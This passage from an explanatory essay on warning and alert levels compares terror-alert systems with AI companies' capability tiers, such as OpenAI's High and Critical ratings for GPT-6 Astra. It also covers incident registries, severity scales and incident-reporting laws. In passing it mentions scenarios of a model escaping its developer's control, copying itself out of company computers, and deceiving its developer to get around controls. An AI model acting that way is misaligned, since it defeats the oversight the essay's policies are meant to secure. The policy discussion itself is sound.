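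Officials probably kept the level raised partly because they had more to lose by lowering it. An official who lowers it a week before an attack will be blamed, while one who leaves it at orange for a year causes only small harms that nobody traces back to the decision. The task force proposed that a raised level should drop again within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* quotes its members as writing, "The escalators need to run both ways." Under the proposal, officials would have to defend keeping an alert instead of ending it.

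The National Terrorism Advisory System, which replaced the colours in 2011, adopted this idea. It had two levels. An "elevated" alert warned of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warned of one that was credible, specific and impending, according to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*. Every alert had an end date, which officials could extend if they learned something new. City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* adds that some alerts would go only to the police or the companies affected.

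The new system had the opposite problem. Officials issued no alerts in its first four years, and in December 2015 they added a milder notice, the "bulletin", for general threats that did not meet the standard for an alert. They renewed these bulletins repeatedly in the following years. The higher levels stayed rare, but officials still felt a need to tell people about vague, continuing danger, which the original two levels did not cover.

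End dates also suit terrorist plots, which may collapse or turn out to be rumours, better than they suit tsunamis. In the tsunamis of 2010 and 2025, many people went home before the largest wave. When a warning reaches its end date, someone should therefore review the evidence, and the date alone should not count as an all-clear.

### High, Critical and the case of GPT-6 Astra

The best-known AI warning levels are the ones companies set for their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Under the April 2025 version, a model is *High* if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and *Critical* if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model, and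 also during development for a Critical one.

Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. A model needed stronger protections if it crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

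OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, also as a precaution. Less than seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cyber abilities.

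There is a good case that the Critical level worked. The possibility of a Critical rating was one reason for OpenAI's costly training pause in August. The company then restricted the ability that had caused the concern and released the rest of Astra. Withholding Astra altogether would have deprived people of its harmless uses, and if a Critical rating always stopped a release, the company would have a stronger motive to avoid giving one.

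The case against this is that OpenAI used its gravest word, "Critical", and released the model two days later. Someone who saw only those two events could reasonably conclude that the word means a product is about to go on sale. If nothing visibly bad follows, that person will remember Astra as a true but minor warning, or even a false alarm. Two days also left outsiders almost no time to respond.

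Both readings can be right, because engineers and the public used the level for different purposes. Engineers used it as a trigger for safeguards, and it seems to have led to real ones, though the attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI reason to adopt many of them. The level was a weak signal to the public, but no poll has tested how people understood it, so whether it made later warnings less effective is a guess.

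The name "Critical" adds to the confusion, as "pandemic" did in 2009. A Critical rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, but most people would take it to describe how dangerous the released product is. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels and measured the risk that remained after safeguards. The company promised not to release a model that was still High by that measure. Publishing two ratings, one for the model's abilities and one for the remaining risk, would make it clearer why a model with Critical abilities might still be safe enough to sell.

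Ability ratings are also unlikely to fall, because a trained model does not become less capable with time and its successors will usually be more capable. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so if its next few flagship models all reach that level, the public will learn no more from the rating than it did from permanent orange. The company would then need a separate, temporary alert for an actual emergency, such as a model that has escaped its control.

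### Responses fixed in advance

A warning level is more effective if people have already decided what to do when it is reached. Then someone who is tired, busy or sceptical only has to check whether the condition has been met. OpenAI's rule that staff pause an activity if they cannot clear a severe alert within 30 minutes works like this. The rule doesn't help if nobody notices the alert, but it means staff don't have to argue during a severe alert about who has the authority to pause.

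Tests of AI models often give unclear results, so the plan also has to cover cases where the right warning level is uncertain. Both companies have applied a higher level when they could not rule out that a model belonged there. This stops managers from waiting for proof, but it will also produce more false alarms as models approach a threshold.

The larger weakness is that a company can rewrite its own promise. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) says the leading developers' policies firmly commit them to halt or withhold a model without the required safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

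A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world could end up in more danger. But competitors are nearly always close behind, so a pledge with this exception may never apply when it is needed. Anthropic's delay in the autumn shows that a company can slow down without a binding pledge. Outsiders could not have relied on that delay, however, because it depended on one chief executive's judgement at the time.

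Mengesha proposes making the promises public and comparable. A public authority would keep a *Scenario Response Registry* listing possible emergencies and each organisation's plan for them. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The scenarios would include cases that current policies miss, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself.

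AI companies could find it easier to cooperate if they knew each other's plans. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a catastrophe. When players were unsure where the danger threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. An AI company may likewise refuse to pause because it doesn't know whether its rivals would. A registry would let it promise to pause if its rivals did.

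Organisations can still break a published plan, so Mengesha suggests that they put up a bond and lose it if they fail to act. But if a pause cost a company $500 million and the bond were $50 million, the company would save $450 million by breaking its promise, leaving aside its reputation and the danger itself. Companies would resist a bond large enough to remove that incentive. The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha presents it as better than no coordination, without claiming that it would guarantee a response.

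### Scales for incidents that have already happened

Unlike capability levels, which describe what a model might do, a shared severity scale would describe what an AI system has done. Journalists, companies and governments could then use the same word for the same kind of event. Mengesha points to the nuclear industry, where a common vocabulary lets organisations understand an incident quickly without arguing about terms.

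The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 1 to 7, and each step is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. An event in which nobody was hurt can still reach level 3 if enough safety barriers failed. Counting failed safeguards would also be valuable in a scale for AI. The Hugging Face attack would score low for physical harm and much higher for failed safeguards, and publishing both scores would make the attack harder to dismiss as minor.

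A severity scale is a poor emergency alarm, though, because the facts needed to rate an event come in slowly. Japanese authorities first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then at 5, and did not raise it to 7 until a month after it began. AI incidents are also harder to classify than nuclear ones. Mengesha notes that a hacking incident may spread into a biology laboratory's safety systems, and that psychological harm to users may build up gradually. In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions that separate AI hazards, incidents, serious incidents and disasters. They are a start, but governments have not adopted them as a common scale with agreed responses.

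Duties to report incidents have advanced further. As of December 2026:

| Place | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents | In force since August 2025 |
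| New York | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. Under California's law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This spares officials trivial reports, but it could also exclude a serious near miss. Europe's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the type of harm, which amounts to a rough severity scale. All three places use different scales.

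### A checklist, and signs of failure

An organisation designing a warning scale for AI could begin with these rules:

- Send an alarm only to people who can act on it in time, and record everything else.
- Give every level its own action, a person responsible and a deadline.
- Write down what evidence triggers the highest level, and what happens if tests cannot rule it out.
- Let employees raise the highest level provisionally, and have someone outside the project confirm it.
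- Set a date by which someone must justify keeping the level or lower it.
- Publish the model's abilities, the risk left after safeguards and the probability of harm separately.

A warning level that never changes may reflect a steady danger, badly set thresholds, or a failure to apply them. Applying the criteria to past incidents would help show which. If the level rises but never falls, the organisation should check whether the danger has lasted or officials are afraid to end the alert.

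The most serious sign is that reaching the top level changes nothing. Each time the organisation uses that level, it should be able to name something it stopped, delayed or restricted as a result. If it can't, the audience has good reason to ignore that level next time.
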